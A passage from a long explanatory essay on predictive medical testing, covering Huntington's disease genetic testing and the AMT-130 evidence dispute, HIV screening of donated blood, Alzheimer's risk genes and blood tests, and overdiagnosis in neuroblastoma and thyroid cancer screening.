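The volunteers also received counselling and support. Patient organisations and neurologists drew up international guidelines for the test, including a widely used version published in 1994, and clinics in many countries adopted some form of them. A person who wants the test first meets a genetic counsellor, who explains the disease, how families inherit it and what the test cannot show. They discuss who else the result would affect, and what it might mean for work and insurance. The guidelines recommend waiting at least a month after receiving this information before deciding whether to take the test, and suggest bringing a companion. Clinic staff give the result in person and offer support afterwards.

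The person can withdraw from testing at any point, even when the result is ready and only the final appointment remains. Some people discover whether they want to know only when they are about to find out. Those who receive results have therefore had several chances to change their minds, which makes the psychological studies even less representative of everyone at risk.

Clinics generally do not test healthy children, even at their parents' request, because someone tested as a child can't decide as an adult not to know. More than four in five British adults at risk have not taken the test, so routine testing in childhood would mostly give people information they would not have sought. Baig and colleagues count 68 tests on people under 18, less than 1% of the total, and explain that clinics made exceptions when a result would help plan a young person's care.

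No trial has compared the full protocol with a quicker one, so it isn't clear how much of the good outcome is due to counselling and how much to the kind of people who volunteer. Baig and colleagues list the protocol's inflexibility, and the travel and missed work it involves, among the possible reasons for low uptake. Anderson points out that people who decide against the test usually get no counselling, although they live with the same risk.

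### The right not to know

The protocol assumes that people are entitled to refuse information about their own health, even when someone else already has it. A Council of Europe convention recognised this *right not to know* in 1997. In PHAROS, which put the right into practice, participants gave blood for genetic analysis on the understanding that researchers would never tell them the results.

Respecting the right not to know is harder when relatives disagree. Suppose a woman's grandfather had Huntington's disease, and her father, who is at 50% risk, doesn't want to know whether he has the gene. Her own risk is 25%. If she tests positive, her father must have the gene too, because she could only have inherited it through him. Baig and colleagues count 642 tests on people at 25% risk, about 7% of the total, although their figures don't show how many of these people had a parent who objected.

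A negative result also changes the father's estimated risk, though by less. Among 12 families like this one, six fathers would carry the gene, and three of their daughters would inherit it. The other nine daughters would test negative, but three of them would have a father who carries the gene. His risk would therefore fall from one in two to one in three.

The 1994 guidelines tell counsellors to seek agreement between parent and child. If they can't agree, most of the patient representatives who helped write the guidelines thought the adult child's right to know should come first. A daughter may be deciding whether to have children, and her father's refusal would otherwise make that decision for her. She can promise not to tell him her result, but if it is bad, she would have to hide her grief from him for years.

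Prospective parents who do not want to know whether they will get Huntington's can use *exclusion testing* during a pregnancy. It shows whether the fetus inherited the relevant chromosome from the affected grandparent or the healthy one, without testing the parent. A fetus with the healthy grandparent's chromosome is not at risk, while one with the affected grandparent's has the same 50% risk as the parent. Couples who end every pregnancy at 50% risk will, on average, end one unaffected pregnancy for each affected one. Some have accepted this, which suggests how strongly they wanted to avoid learning the parent's status.

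### What people used the results for

Baig and colleagues had recorded reasons for testing from 4,743 people, about half the total, who could give more than one.

| Reason for taking the test | Share of people |
|---|---|
| To reduce uncertainty | 70.5% |
| To plan for the future | 57.7% |
| To give information to relatives | 38.3% |
| To make decisions about having children | 23.0% |
| Hope for future treatments | 9.6% |

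Fewer than one in ten people mentioned treatment. Most of what people wanted was personal utility, though a decision about having children can also spare another person the disease. The NHS offers couples testing during pregnancy, or IVF in which embryos are tested and only those without the long repeat are implanted.

People gave these reasons before they had a result, so they don't show how many later changed their plans. A negative result removes nearly all the uncertainty, but people with a positive result know they will get the disease without knowing when. Some then watch themselves for early signs, such as dropping a cup.

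Clinical trials have given people another reason to take the test. A company testing a drug on people without symptoms usually needs participants who know they carry the gene. Anderson worries that such trials will push people to take a test they have avoided for years and that may still not be in their interest. Someone who takes the test to enter a trial might be turned down or receive a drug that fails, and would still know their test result.

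### AMT-130 and the argument over its evidence

In September 2025, a company reported for the first time that a drug had slowed Huntington's disease in people. The drug, AMT-130, is a gene therapy that a surgeon injects into the striatum, a region deep in the brain that the disease damages badly. A harmless virus delivers genetic instructions that reduce production of the protein huntingtin, and the developers hope one dose will last for life.

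uniQure (2025), the company behind the drug, reported on 12 people three years after a high dose. Their average score on a scale that combines movement, thinking and daily functioning had fallen by 0.38 points. The company compared them with 940 similar people in Enroll-HD, an observational study of people affected by the disease, whose scores had fallen by 1.52. Since 0.38 is a quarter of 1.52, uniQure described this as a 75% slowing. The difference was too large to be a likely product of chance, but that only helps if the two groups were alike to begin with. Statisticians can match patients on what a registry records. They cannot match them on what it leaves out, and people who volunteer for experimental brain surgery may be unusual in ways that affect how they fare.

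The American part of the study included a fairer but short comparison, in which 16 patients were randomly assigned to receive the drug and 10 to have a sham operation. After 12 months there was no statistically significant difference between the groups. HDBuzz's *The road ahead for uniQure* (2026) notes that the groups were very small and that this part of the study was designed to check safety. Huntington's also progresses so slowly that a real benefit could be hard to see in a year. Some of the sham patients then received the drug, so the study could not produce a randomised comparison at three years.

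In November 2025 uniQure announced that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) no longer considered the comparison with patients outside the trial sufficient. uniQure's shares fell 49% in a day, according to Bloomberg's *UniQure Tumbles After ‘Surprising’ Pivot by FDA on Drug Data* (2025). The company reported in March 2026 that the agency wanted a new randomised trial with sham surgery. That month, Erman and Singh quoted an unnamed senior FDA official in a Reuters report who called the drug a "failed product". The official accepted that treated patients had done 75% better than the comparison group, but denied that "those people are a fair comparator".

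The Huntington's Disease Society of America declined to address the official's remarks directly, but warned that a long new trial could seriously harm patients. Those who spent two years in a control group would suffer irreversible brain damage during that time, and the drug might then come too late. That harm should affect how much doubt a regulator tolerates, though it doesn't make the existing comparison any fairer. Patients who are losing their faculties can reasonably tolerate more doubt than the FDA usually does.

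By June the FDA had reversed its position again and agreed to consider an application based on the same three-year data. *UniQure to file gene therapy for approval, reflecting major shifts at FDA* (Bell, 2026) links the decision to the departures of Marty Makary, who had led the agency, and Vinay Prasad, who had headed its centre for gene therapies and vaccines. The company applied for approval in the United States and Britain in September.

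The four-year results, released later that month, were weaker. uniQure (2026) reported a 44% slowing on the combined scale, which was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.144). The high-dose patients had lost 0.90 points on average, compared with 0.38 a year earlier. A separate measure of daily functioning held up better, with a 61% slowing. Five patients had serious treatment-related inflammation of the nervous system, and all recovered.

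uniQure attributes part of the decline in the drug's estimated effect to the comparison group. By the fourth year, 53% of the data for the matched Enroll-HD patients was missing, and the patients who left had been deteriorating faster than those who stayed. Their absence would make the comparison group look healthier than it was, and the drug less effective. This is plausible, and when uniQure used an older version of the comparison group, the estimated slowing rose to 54%. But the company ran that analysis after seeing the results, and the fact that the estimate changes this much with the choice of comparison group gives some support to the FDA's original objection.

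The FDA is reviewing the company's application for accelerated approval, which would let the company sell the drug while gathering more data. A decision is due by May 2027, and the FDA may ask independent experts to discuss the evidence in public. HDBuzz reports that the company is preparing a trial of about 200 people, two-thirds of whom will receive AMT-130 while the others have standard care for three years. If that trial fails, the FDA can withdraw the drug. The trial will solve the problem of unlike groups. But without sham surgery, patients will know whether they received AMT-130, which could affect how they report their daily functioning.

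Other drugs aim to lower huntingtin. Brezosiran, which doctors inject into the spinal fluid, reduced the harmful form of the protein there by up to about 64% in early results, according to HDBuzz's *EHDN 2026 Part 2*. Its maker, Alnylam, plans a large trial in 2027. Skyhawk is testing a daily pill called SKY-0515. But lowering the protein doesn't guarantee that patients will benefit. In 2021, Roche stopped dosing in a large trial of tominersen, an earlier drug of this kind, after patients on the more frequent dose had done worse than those on placebo.

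Manufacturing Chemist's *Huntington's breakthrough* (2025) reported hopes that the AMT-130 results would persuade more people at risk to take the test. Those hopes may be premature, because the patients in the main results already had early symptoms. There is still no evidence that the therapy helps people who test positive but have no symptoms.

### Did the test help to produce the treatments?

The discovery of the gene clearly helped the search for treatments by giving researchers a target. Drugs such as AMT-130 and brezosiran work by interfering with what the gene produces. But HDBuzz's *A Brief History of HD Clinical Trials* dates the first trial of a huntingtin-lowering drug to 2015, 22 years after the discovery. The trials of the late 1990s tested drugs for symptoms because nobody yet knew how to act on the gene. Researchers first needed ways to silence genes and deliver treatments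 into cells, and much of that work came from outside Huntington's research.

Telling healthy people their results contributed less to AMT-130, because its trials enrolled patients with symptoms, whom doctors could have found without a predictive test. Testing did help researchers recruit carriers who were still well. PREDICT-HD, for example, enrolled people who had already chosen to take the test, and uniQure used the study's data as a further check on AMT-130's three-year results. Studies like this will matter more when companies try to treat people before symptoms begin, because researchers need to know how quickly carriers decline without treatment.

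The registries have had the most direct effect. Without Enroll-HD, uniQure would have had no comparison group at three years and probably no application before the FDA. But people could help this kind of research without learning their own results. The PHAROS volunteers, who had chosen not to know, let scientists study their genes and follow their health for years.

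## What were HIV and Alzheimer's tests good for before there were effective drugs?

Blood banks used the first HIV test to reject infected donations, which prevented thousands of infections in the United States when doctors had no drug for the disease. Alzheimer's disease doesn't spread, so its tests could not protect other people in this way. They have been most useful to researchers, who need to find people in the earliest stages of the disease to try drugs on.

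### Keeping HIV out of donated blood

HIV, the virus that causes AIDS, destroys immune cells over many years, and infected people can feel well while passing it on. In March 1985 the FDA licensed a blood test for antibodies, proteins the immune system makes in response to the virus. The first drug, AZT, followed in 1987. Drug combinations that could control the infection for years arrived around 1996.

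The FDA licensed the test for screening donated blood, not for diagnosing AIDS. The US Centers for Disease Control (CDC) later estimated that about 12,000 living Americans had caught HIV from transfusions between 1978 and 1984. Blood banks had already reduced the danger by asking people at high risk not to donate. Busch and colleagues (1991) estimated that the risk of infection in San Francisco peaked at about 1.1% per unit of blood in late 1982 and fell well before the test arrived. But these requests could not stop donors who didn't know they were at risk or wouldn't admit it.

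In 1985 about 4 in every 10,000 American blood donations contained HIV antibodies. Donegan and colleagues (1990) used stored samples to trace patients who had received such blood just before screening began, and found that 111 of 124 had become infected. At about 12 million donations a year, that implies the test was preventing more than 4,000 infections annually. This estimate is rough because it assumes one recipient per donation, although blood banks often divide a donation between patients, and because it includes recipients so ill that they would soon have died of something else.

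Most of the positive results were false. In the first weeks of screening, about 25 in every 10,000 donations repeatedly tested positive, and a more specific test confirmed only about one in six of those. The false positives were a minor problem for blood banks, because throwing away a good unit of blood does little harm compared with infecting a patient, but they were a serious problem for donors who took the result as news about their own health.

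Screening could even have made the blood supply less safe. Officials feared that people at high risk would donate just to find out whether they had the virus, and blood from a newly infected donor can pass the test because antibodies take weeks to appear. The federal government therefore paid for separate sites where people could take the test free, often under a number instead of a name. These sites had tested nearly 80,000 people by the end of 1985, and about 17% were positive.

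### Why some gay organisations advised against the test

Gay Men's Health Crisis, an AIDS charity in New York, warned gay men against taking the HIV test. Doctors had no treatment to offer and could not yet say how many people with antibodies would become ill. The advice to use condoms was the same whatever the result, so the test seemed to offer no benefit, and it had serious drawbacks. Employers, landlords and insurers could turn away someone known to be infected. The US military began rejecting infected recruits in October 1985. Gay sex was still a crime in about half the states, and some commentators were calling for quarantine, so men had good reason to fear a government list of names.

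According to Ronald Bayer's history of the dispute, *Private Acts, Social Consequences* (1989), public health officials answered that people who knew they were infected would take more care to protect their partners, and that women could consider the result when deciding about pregnancy. From 1986 the CDC recommended offering voluntary testing and counselling to people at increased risk.

Later evidence partly supports both sides. Weinhardt and colleagues (1999) combined 27 studies of sexual behaviour after testing. People who tested positive, and couples in which only one partner was infected, reduced unprotected sex more than untested people did, but people who tested negative did not. Testing therefore seems to have protected some partners, as officials had hoped. Most of the studies did not assign people to testing at random, so some of those who changed their behaviour may have been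 planning to do so anyway.

The two sides disagreed less about privacy, because people who expected their names to leak would avoid the test, and officials needed them to take it. California required written consent for the test from 1985 and restricted disclosure of the results. New York passed a similar law in 1988 that also required counselling before the test. These rules were stricter than those for most blood tests, which doctors usually ordered without a special form.

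### What changed when drugs arrived

AZT gave people with symptoms a reason to want a diagnosis. In the trial that led to its approval, 19 of the 137 patients on placebo died, compared with 1 of the 145 on the drug. In 1989, an American trial found that AZT delayed illness in infected people who still felt well. Doctors had also begun using drugs to prevent a pneumonia that killed many AIDS patients. Gay Men's Health Crisis changed its position and encouraged people at risk to consider the test.

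The case for early AZT turned out to be weak. The Concorde trial, which reported its full results in 1994, assigned 1,749 infected people without symptoms to start the drug immediately or wait until they became ill. After three years, 92% of the first group and 94% of the second were alive. Early treatment raised patients' counts of an important immune cell but did not help them live longer. The pneumonia drugs were a better reason to get tested, since doctors could start them once a patient's immune cells fell to a dangerous level.

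AZT could also reduce the risk that a pregnant woman would pass HIV to her baby. In a 1994 trial, about 25% of the babies born to infected women on placebo caught the virus, compared with 8% when the women and their newborns received AZT. A pregnant woman now had a strong reason to take the test, even if the drug did little for her own long-term health.

Concorde and the trial in pregnancy both required a test for infection in people who felt well. The test also let researchers follow infected people from an early stage. Nearly 5,000 gay and bisexual men joined an American study called MACS in 1984 and 1985 and gave blood regularly. Mellors and colleagues (1996) used stored samples from the study to show that the amount of virus in a man's blood predicted how soon he would fall ill. Researchers could then judge a drug partly by whether it reduced the virus within weeks, without waiting years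 for deaths.

American deaths from HIV fell by almost half in 1997, the year after combination treatment became widely available. In 2006 the CDC recommended routine testing for everyone aged 13 to 64 unless they declined, with no separate consent form. The case for testing people without symptoms grew stronger in 2015, when the START trial of 4,685 people found that immediate treatment cut serious illness and death by 57% compared with waiting.

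### Telling people about an Alzheimer's risk gene

Researchers studying Alzheimer's testing randomly assigned people to learn or not learn their result for a gene called APOE, which nobody had done for Huntington's. One version of the gene, ε4, raises the risk of Alzheimer's, and Green (2015) estimates that about 25% of people carry it. The neurologist Marwan Sabbagh, interviewed by Kan (2026) in *Should People Without Symptoms Get an Alzheimer’s Blood Test?*, puts the lifetime risk at about 60% for someone with two copies. An APOE result therefore predicts disease with much less certainty than a positive Huntington's test does.

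In the first REVEAL trial, 162 healthy adults who had a parent with Alzheimer's received an estimate of their own risk. Of these, 111 learned their APOE result and received an estimate that included it. The other 51 received an estimate based only on family history and sex. Green and colleagues (2009) measured the participants' distress over the following year.

| Average score over the year (higher is worse) | Told their APOE result | Not told |
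|---|---|---|
| Anxiety, out of 63 | 4.5 | 4.4 |
| Depression, out of 60 | 8.8 | 8.7 |
| Distress about the test, out of 75 | 6.9 | 7.5 |

None of these differences was statistically significant. People who learned that they carried ε4 did not score significantly worse than the untold group either, a comparison that matters because relief among people with good news could have offset distress among carriers in the averages. Carriers were, however, more distressed about the test than people who learned that they did not carry ε4.

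A smaller study that used direct questions found more unhappiness. The review *Psychological, behavioral and social effects of disclosing Alzheimer's disease biomarkers* reports that 8 of 27 carriers felt depressed about their result after a month and 4 still did after ten months, compared with none of the 49 non-carriers. The standard questionnaires in REVEAL may miss this kind of sadness, which need not amount to an illness.

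People acted on the results even though doctors had nothing specific to recommend. *Health Behavior Changes After Genetic Risk Assessment for Alzheimer Disease* (Chao, Roberts and colleagues) found that about half of the carriers reported changing their behaviour to prevent Alzheimer's within a year, compared with about a quarter of non-carriers. Many had turned to vitamins and supplements, which had no proven benefit. Zick and colleagues (2005) found that carriers who learned their result were nearly six times as likely to have changed their long-term care insurance as people who had not learned theirs. Changing cover makes sense for carriers, but insurers will raise prices for everyone if mainly high-risk customers buy it.

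Knowing the result may also affect memory. The review *Disclosure of Genetic Risk Factors for Alzheimer’s Disease to Cognitively Healthy Individuals* describes evidence that disclosure worsened people's opinion of their memory and their scores on objective tests. If so, a healthy person could mistake the effect of the news for the start of the disease.

Huntington's research left open how much counselling people need, and the second REVEAL trial, with 343 adults, helps answer that. According to *CONNECT4 APOE*, a later trial of ways to deliver APOE results, a short brochure was no worse than extensive preparation when a genetic counsellor still took the sample and explained the result. Applying this to Huntington's would be risky because the news is much worse. The REVEAL volunteers were also unusually well educated, and the trials excluded people with serious anxiety or depression.

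### From brain scans to blood tests

APOE shows inherited risk. *Biomarkers*, which are measurable signs of a process in the body, can show whether Alzheimer's has begun to affect the brain. The disease involves clumps of a protein called amyloid and tangles of another called tau, which for decades doctors could see reliably only after death. In 2012 the FDA approved the first tracer for amyloid scans, a slightly radioactive substance that sticks to the clumps and shows up on the scan. The scans are expensive, and many patients live far from a scanner.

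Blood tests are much easier. The most promising measure *p-tau217*, an altered form of tau whose level in the blood closely follows the amount of amyloid in the brain. The FDA has cleared four blood tests for Alzheimer's since May 2025, all for people who already have signs or symptoms of cognitive impairment.

| Cleared | Test | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Lumipulse, the ratio of p-tau217 to a form of amyloid | Helping specialists detect amyloid |
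| October 2025 | Elecsys pTau181 | Ruling out amyloid in primary care |
| 20 August 2026 | PrecivityAD2 | Helping to detect amyloid in adults as young as 40 |
| 24 August 2026 | Elecsys pTau217 | Detecting amyloid or ruling it out |

Alzheimer Europe's *FDA approves Roche's blood test to rule out AD pathology* (2025) reports that 97.9% of negative results were correct in a study of 312 people given the second of these tests. A negative result can therefore help a family doctor decide to look for another cause of a patient's memory problems. The latest test to gain clearance can help rule Alzheimer's in or out, according to the Alzheimer's Association (2026), a large American patient and research charity. That test was already approved for sale in the European Union, as Alzheimer Europe's *Roche receives CE mark for pTau217 blood test* (2026) reported in May.

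### Should people without symptoms take one?

Professional advice is still against testing people without cognitive impairment for Alzheimer's. The Alzheimer's Association's 2025 guidance covers only people with cognitive impairment who are seeing a specialist, and warns that many tests on the market are not accurate enough. For family doctors, the association's *Decision Support Tool for the Use of BBMs for Alzheimer's Disease Pathology* (2026) suggests a blood test only after an assessment points to impairment and the doctor has looked for other causes. It also tells doctors to consider whether the result would affect any decision.

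Alzheimer's blood tests predict the risk of cognitive impairment in healthy people. Buckley and colleagues (2026) combined six studies of 2,684 older adults with normal cognition, about 478 of whom later developed cognitive impairment. Mass General Brigham's *Blood-Based Test Can Predict Risk of Developing Symptoms of Alzheimer's* reports that people with very high p-tau217 had a 38% risk of impairment within five years and a 78% risk within ten. The Alzheimer's Association's *Blood Test May Help Predict Risk of Cognitive Decline Due to Alzheimer's* (2026) puts these risks at 15% and 45% for people with moderately raised levels.

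The ten-year figures are shaky because the researchers had followed people for less than five years on average. The estimates therefore depend heavily on a statistical model and on the few people who stayed longer. An earlier abstract of the same research, which used slightly different data, gave a ten-year risk of 63% for the highest group. Either way, many people with a worrying result will still be well in five years.

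Reisa Sperling, the study's senior author, does not recommend the test to people without symptoms, because "our medical advice would remain the same regardless of test results". Doctors would tell everyone to exercise, eat well and sleep. New York's gay organisations made much the same argument about HIV testing in 1985, when the advice was to use condoms whatever the result.

People are taking the tests anyway. Oman Observer's *Blood tests to predict Alzheimer’s are causing confusion and distress* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report, describes a 70-year-old woman who responded to a high result by exercising more, changing her diet and checking that her will was up to date. She thought the news had given her a useful push. Another woman, aged 58, wondered how long she could work and whether to bring forward a trip to Paris. Jeff Williamson, a specialist in geriatric medicine, has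 seen two to three dozen patients with normal cognition who took the test, and says some now become anxious whenever they misplace their keys.

Some of these people are worried about a wrong result. Kidney disease and muscle damage can both distort the result, and one doctor suspects that a woman's sample gave a false positive because its dry ice melted over a holiday weekend. Even a correct result can cause trouble with life and long-term care insurers, much as an HIV result could in 1985. The woman who changed her diet could have done so without a test, but she might not have. That possible benefit is a reason to let informed adults take the test, but hardly a reason to invite everyone over 60 to take it.

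### What the approved drugs do

Two antibodies that clear amyloid from the brain, lecanemab and donanemab, are on sale for people with early symptoms. They slow decline but don't stop it. In a trial of 1,795 people, those on lecanemab worsened by 1.21 points over 18 months on an 18-point scale of thinking and daily functioning, compared with 1.66 on placebo, a difference of 0.45 points, or 27%. In donanemab's main trial, the difference was about 0.7 points on the same scale. Eli Lilly (2023), which makes donanemab, reported that it slowed decline by 35%, as measured on a different scale in patients with less advanced tau. Critics doubt that patients or their families would notice differences this small.

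The harms are easier to see. Scans showed brain swelling in about 13% of people on lecanemab and 24% of those on donanemab. The swelling usually caused no symptoms and went away, but investigators linked three deaths in the donanemab trial to the treatment. People with two copies of ε4 have the highest risk of both Alzheimer's and swelling. The European Union's approval of donanemab excludes them, as *Efficacy and safety of donanemab in the European eligible population* (2026) notes. Doctors are now advised to check APOE before treatment, so a test that once had no medical use now has one. A patient's children can also learn something about their own risk from the result.

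The benefit may grow with time, but the evidence for this is weaker. EconoTimes' *Eisai and Biogen Report Five-Year Leqembi Results Against External Cohorts* (2026) reports a gap of 2.05 points after five years between people on lecanemab, sold as Leqembi, and people in an outside study. The randomised comparison had ended at 18 months, so the five-year comparison is not randomised, a weakness it shares with the AMT-130 results for Huntington's.

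### Enrolling people before they have symptoms

Many researchers think the antibodies would work better if patients received them before amyloid causes damage. Eli Lilly (2023) found that treatment slowed decline by 60% among participants at the earliest stage. This is encouraging, but people at that stage decline slowly, so a small difference in points can look like a large percentage. Only a trial in people who have amyloid but no symptoms can show whether earlier treatment works better, and researchers could not run one without a test to find those people.

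Biomarkers had already exposed a flaw in trials of patients with symptoms. Researchers scanned some participants in trials of bapineuzumab, an earlier antibody, and found that about a third of those without ε4 had no significant amyloid. The drug was meant to remove amyloid, so it could not have helped them.

The A4 study was the first large trial of an amyloid antibody in symptom-free people chosen by scan. Researchers had to scan 4,486 volunteers to find 1,323 with raised amyloid. They gave 1,169 people either the antibody solanezumab or a placebo for about four and a half years, and reported in 2023 that the drug had not slowed decline. But data from the participants helped Buckley and colleagues work out what p-tau217 predicts, which improved the test that researchers will use to recruit for later trials.

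Blood tests reduce the number of scans and can make a trial smaller. Suppose researchers need 300 people on placebo to become impaired within five years. At the risks above, they would need to enrol about 2,000 people with moderately raised p-tau217, but only about 790 with very high levels. The smaller trial costs less, though its result might not apply to people at lower risk.

Two large trials are testing the approved antibodies in people without symptoms. TRAILBLAZER-ALZ 3 compares donanemab with placebo and used a p-tau217 blood test to select participants. Its registry entry, *A Donanemab (LY3002813) Study in Participants With Preclinical Alzheimer's Disease*, lists 2,996 participants and an expected completion date of November 2027. Redacción Médica's *El alzhéimer cambia de paradigma y prepara el terreno para su tratamiento* (2026) reported that the trial was still under way in September.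 AHEAD 3-45 is testing lecanemab in about 1,400 people with intermediate or high amyloid levels. Neither trial has yet shown whether early treatment prevents or delays symptoms.

Even a positive result would leave a difficult choice. Suppose 100 healthy people have moderately raised p-tau217, and about 15 of them would become impaired within five years. A drug that prevented a third of those cases would help about five people. If brain swelling were as common as in the earlier trials, 13 to 24 people would have it, though most wouldn't feel it. All 100 would need repeated scans and infusions, although about 85 would have stayed well for those five years without treatment.

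### Does a positive test make a healthy person ill?

In 2024 a group convened by the Alzheimer's Association published criteria that define the disease by its biology. Under these criteria, an abnormal result on an amyloid scan or an accurate enough blood test is sufficient to diagnose Alzheimer's, even in someone with no symptoms. At a conference in July 2026, Sabbagh heard a new name for such cases, "cognitively unimpaired Alzheimer's disease". He says some of his patients with normal cognition and positive biomarkers are terrified.

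Jacobin's *The Profit Motive Behind New Alzheimer’s Treatments* (2026) objects that testing could label millions of Americans as sick and make them customers for dangerous drugs. Lilly does have a commercial interest in testing, since it sells donanemab and helped Roche develop the p-tau217 test that the FDA cleared in August. But the objection is better supported by how often people with amyloid stay well. Brookmeyer and Abdalla (2018) estimated that a 65-year-old woman with amyloid and no other sign of the disease has a 29% chance of ever developing Alzheimer's dementia. For a 90-year-old woman, the chance is about 8%, because she will probably die of something else first. Calling all of these women ill risks the same problems as overdiagnosis in cancer.

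Defenders of the biological definition reply that diseases often begin before they cause symptoms, just as a person has HIV before developing AIDS. They add that the 2024 criteria advise against routine testing of people without symptoms, and that researchers need a common way to describe trial participants.

High cholesterol is a better comparison than HIV, because nearly everyone with untreated HIV eventually becomes seriously ill and most people with amyloid alone do not. Sperling uses the cholesterol comparison herself. Doctors treat high cholesterol as a risk factor and don't tell patients that they already have heart disease. The International Working Group, another panel of Alzheimer's specialists, similarly prefers to call most symptom-free people with positive biomarkers "at risk". That seems the better term in a clinic. Researchers can still enrol these people in the same trials,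 and doctors don't have to tell a healthy 65-year-old that she has a disease whose symptoms she will probably never develop.

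## How did cancer screening harm people whose cancers it found correctly?

Cancer screening harmed people by finding tumours that would never have troubled them, which doctors then treated. Healthy people with amyloid in the brain are safe from unnecessary treatment for now, because regulators have approved no drug for them. But cancer doctors had surgery, radiation and chemotherapy, and for decades they used them on nearly every cancer that screening found. The clearest cases of this harm are a urine test for babies in Japan and neck scans in South Korea, where there is little sign that screening saved anyone. Prostate cancer screening is harder to judge because it does save lives.

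### Why survival rates mislead

If a man who will die of cancer at 70 goes to a doctor with symptoms at 67, he lives for three years after his diagnosis. If screening finds the same tumour when he is 60, and treatment makes no difference, he lives for ten. In a group of such men, screening raises five-year survival from 0 to 100%, but nobody lives longer. Screening brings the diagnosis forward by seven years, called the *lead time*, which the man spends as a cancer patient.

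*Length bias* arises because periodic tests catch slow tumours more often than fast ones. Suppose people take a perfect test every two years. Slow tumours are detectable for more than two years before they cause symptoms, so the test finds all of them. Fast tumours are detectable for only six months, so it finds a quarter of them. Suppose also that slow tumours kill 10% of patients and fast ones kill 80%, however early treatment starts. With 100 tumours of each kind, the results look like this.

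| How doctors found the cancer | Tumours | Deaths | Share of patients who die |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening | 100 slow, 25 fast | 30 | 24% |
| Symptoms | 75 fast | 60 | 80% |

Ninety people die with or without screening, even though it seems to cut the risk of death by more than two-thirds. If screening also finds 200 tumours that grow too slowly ever to cause symptoms, the share of its patients who die drops to 9%, although the same 90 people die. Finding more harmless tumours therefore makes a test's survival figures look better.

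Trials avoid both problems by measuring deaths from the cancer rather than survival after diagnosis. Researchers count these deaths from when people enter the trial, and compare everyone they invited to screening with similar people they did not invite. The invited group includes people who declined, because those who accept tend to be healthier to begin with. Such trials have to be very large, since most participants never get the cancer. For neuroblastoma, a childhood cancer, Estève, Parker and colleagues (1995) calculated in *Is neuroblastoma screening evaluation needed and feasible?* that researchers would have to recruit half a million children a year for five to seven years, and follow an equal number for comparison.

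### Neuroblastoma screening in Japan

That cancer was neuroblastoma, which grows in nerve tissue and mostly affects young children. Screening babies for it seemed likely to save lives. About 90% of children with symptoms have raised levels of certain chemicals in their urine, and a laboratory can measure these from a wet nappy. Doctors also cure about 90% of children diagnosed before the age of 18 months, while children diagnosed later do much worse.

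Kyoto began testing babies for neuroblastoma in 1973, and Japan extended the programme nationwide in the mid-1980s, testing infants at six months. The early results looked excellent. Katanoda's *Neuroblastoma Mass Screening* (2016) reports that survival among Kyoto's patients rose from 17.1% to 72.2% after screening began. Of the 337 infants diagnosed in the first three years of the national programme, 97% were alive in 1990, according to Testing Treatments' *Lessons from neuroblastoma screening*.

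But some neuroblastomas disappear without treatment, and nobody would have known about those without the test. Deaths across the whole population would have been a better guide than survival. Katanoda points out that fewer than 100 children a year died of the disease in all of Japan, so one city would not have had enough deaths for a comparison, even over decades. Officials in New South Wales were planning their own programme when an Australian specialist recalculated the Japanese survival figures from the children's dates of birth instead of their dates of diagnosis. The survival advantage disappeared, and the state dropped its plan.

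Researchers in Quebec and Germany ran the large studies that researchers in Japan had not. They compared areas that offered screening with areas that did not, rather than randomising individual children. Both groups published death rates in 2002. *Screening for Neuroblastoma Using Urinary Catecholamines* (Woods, 2021) gives the Quebec results alongside the final results from Germany, where researchers followed the children for at least ten years.

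| | Quebec | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Age at the test | 3 weeks and 6 months | About 1 year |
| Children in the screened area | About 500,000 | About 2.6 million |
| Children in the comparison areas | About 2.4 million | About 2.1 million |
| Share of families who took part | 91%, then 74% | 61% |
| Neuroblastoma deaths per 100,000, screened area | 4.8 | 3.5 |
| Neuroblastoma deaths per 100,000, comparison areas | 3.3 to 5.3 | 3.8 |

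Screening more than doubled the number of diagnoses in Quebec, from an expected total of about 55 to 118. If the extra cases had been dangerous tumours caught early, fewer children should have fallen ill after their first birthday, but that number did not drop.

The German figures clearly illustrate length bias. *Neuroblastoma screening at one year of age* (Schilling, Spix and colleagues, 2002) reported that the test found cancer in 149 children, 3 of whom died. Another 55 children passed the test but developed neuroblastoma, and 14 of them died. The death rate was 2% in the first group and 25% in the second. Schilling and colleagues estimated that screening overdiagnosed about 7 children in every 100,000. That works out to roughly 100 of the 149 children whose cancers it found.

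Woods explains that the test missed dangerous tumours because some don't release the chemicals it looks for and others grow too fast for a single test in infancy to catch. Some also resist treatment even when they are small. Genetic analysis of the Quebec tumours showed that most of those found by screening were of a kind that would have vanished or responded to mild treatment. The children still had surgery, and some had chemotherapy, both of which can seriously harm a baby.

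Screening also produced many false positives. The National Cancer Institute's *Neuroblastoma Screening (PDQ®)* reports a positive predictive value of 8.4% in Germany, so about eleven of every twelve positive results were false. Doctors often monitored those children for a long time before they could tell the parents there was no cancer.

Japan's health ministry convened a committee in May 2003, and three months later the committee advised stopping the screening. Most local authorities stopped testing within about a year. Some Japanese evidence had favored screening. A ministry-funded study had found 72% lower mortality from neuroblastoma among children who took part than among those who didn't. But only 10% of children had not taken part, and their families may have differed in other ways. The researchers wanted to check whether these children also died more often of unrelated causes, which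 would have revealed such a difference, but the ministry refused them access to the death certificates.

The evidence from after the halt is more convincing. Ioka, Inoue and colleagues (2016), in *Effects of the Cessation of Mass Screening for Neuroblastoma at 6 Months*, used Osaka's cancer registry to compare the years before, during and after screening. Diagnoses fell after screening ended, and deaths did not rise. North America had come close to the same mistake, since some doctors there wanted to start screening newborns without a trial. Woods cites an estimate that waiting for the Quebec results spared 9,200 American and Canadian children unnecessary treatment.

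### Thyroid scans in South Korea

South Korea launched a national cancer screening programme in 1999. It did not cover thyroid cancer, but clinics began offering an ultrasound scan of the neck as an extra, for a small fee that patients paid. *Association between screening and the thyroid cancer “epidemic” in South Korea* (Park, Oh and colleagues, 2016) reports that new cases of thyroid cancer rose from 6.3 per 100,000 people in 1999 to 47.5 in 2009. It became the country's most common cancer.

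Park and colleagues examined the medical records of 5,796 patients. Tumours smaller than 20 millimetres made up 94.4% of the increase between 1999 and 2008, and the median tumour size fell from 18 millimetres to 8. According to the records, screening accounted for about two-thirds of the rise, and much of the rest was found because of symptoms. But by 2008 the median tumour in the symptom group measured 9 millimetres, which is too small for most patients to feel. Many of these patients had probably had a scan too.

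In *Income differences in screening, incidence, postoperative complications, and mortality of thyroid cancer*, Kang, Kim and colleagues (2020) counted 15,943 new adult cases of thyroid cancer in 2006 and 44,174 in 2012, but adult deaths from the disease stayed between 322 and 382 a year from 2006 to 2015.

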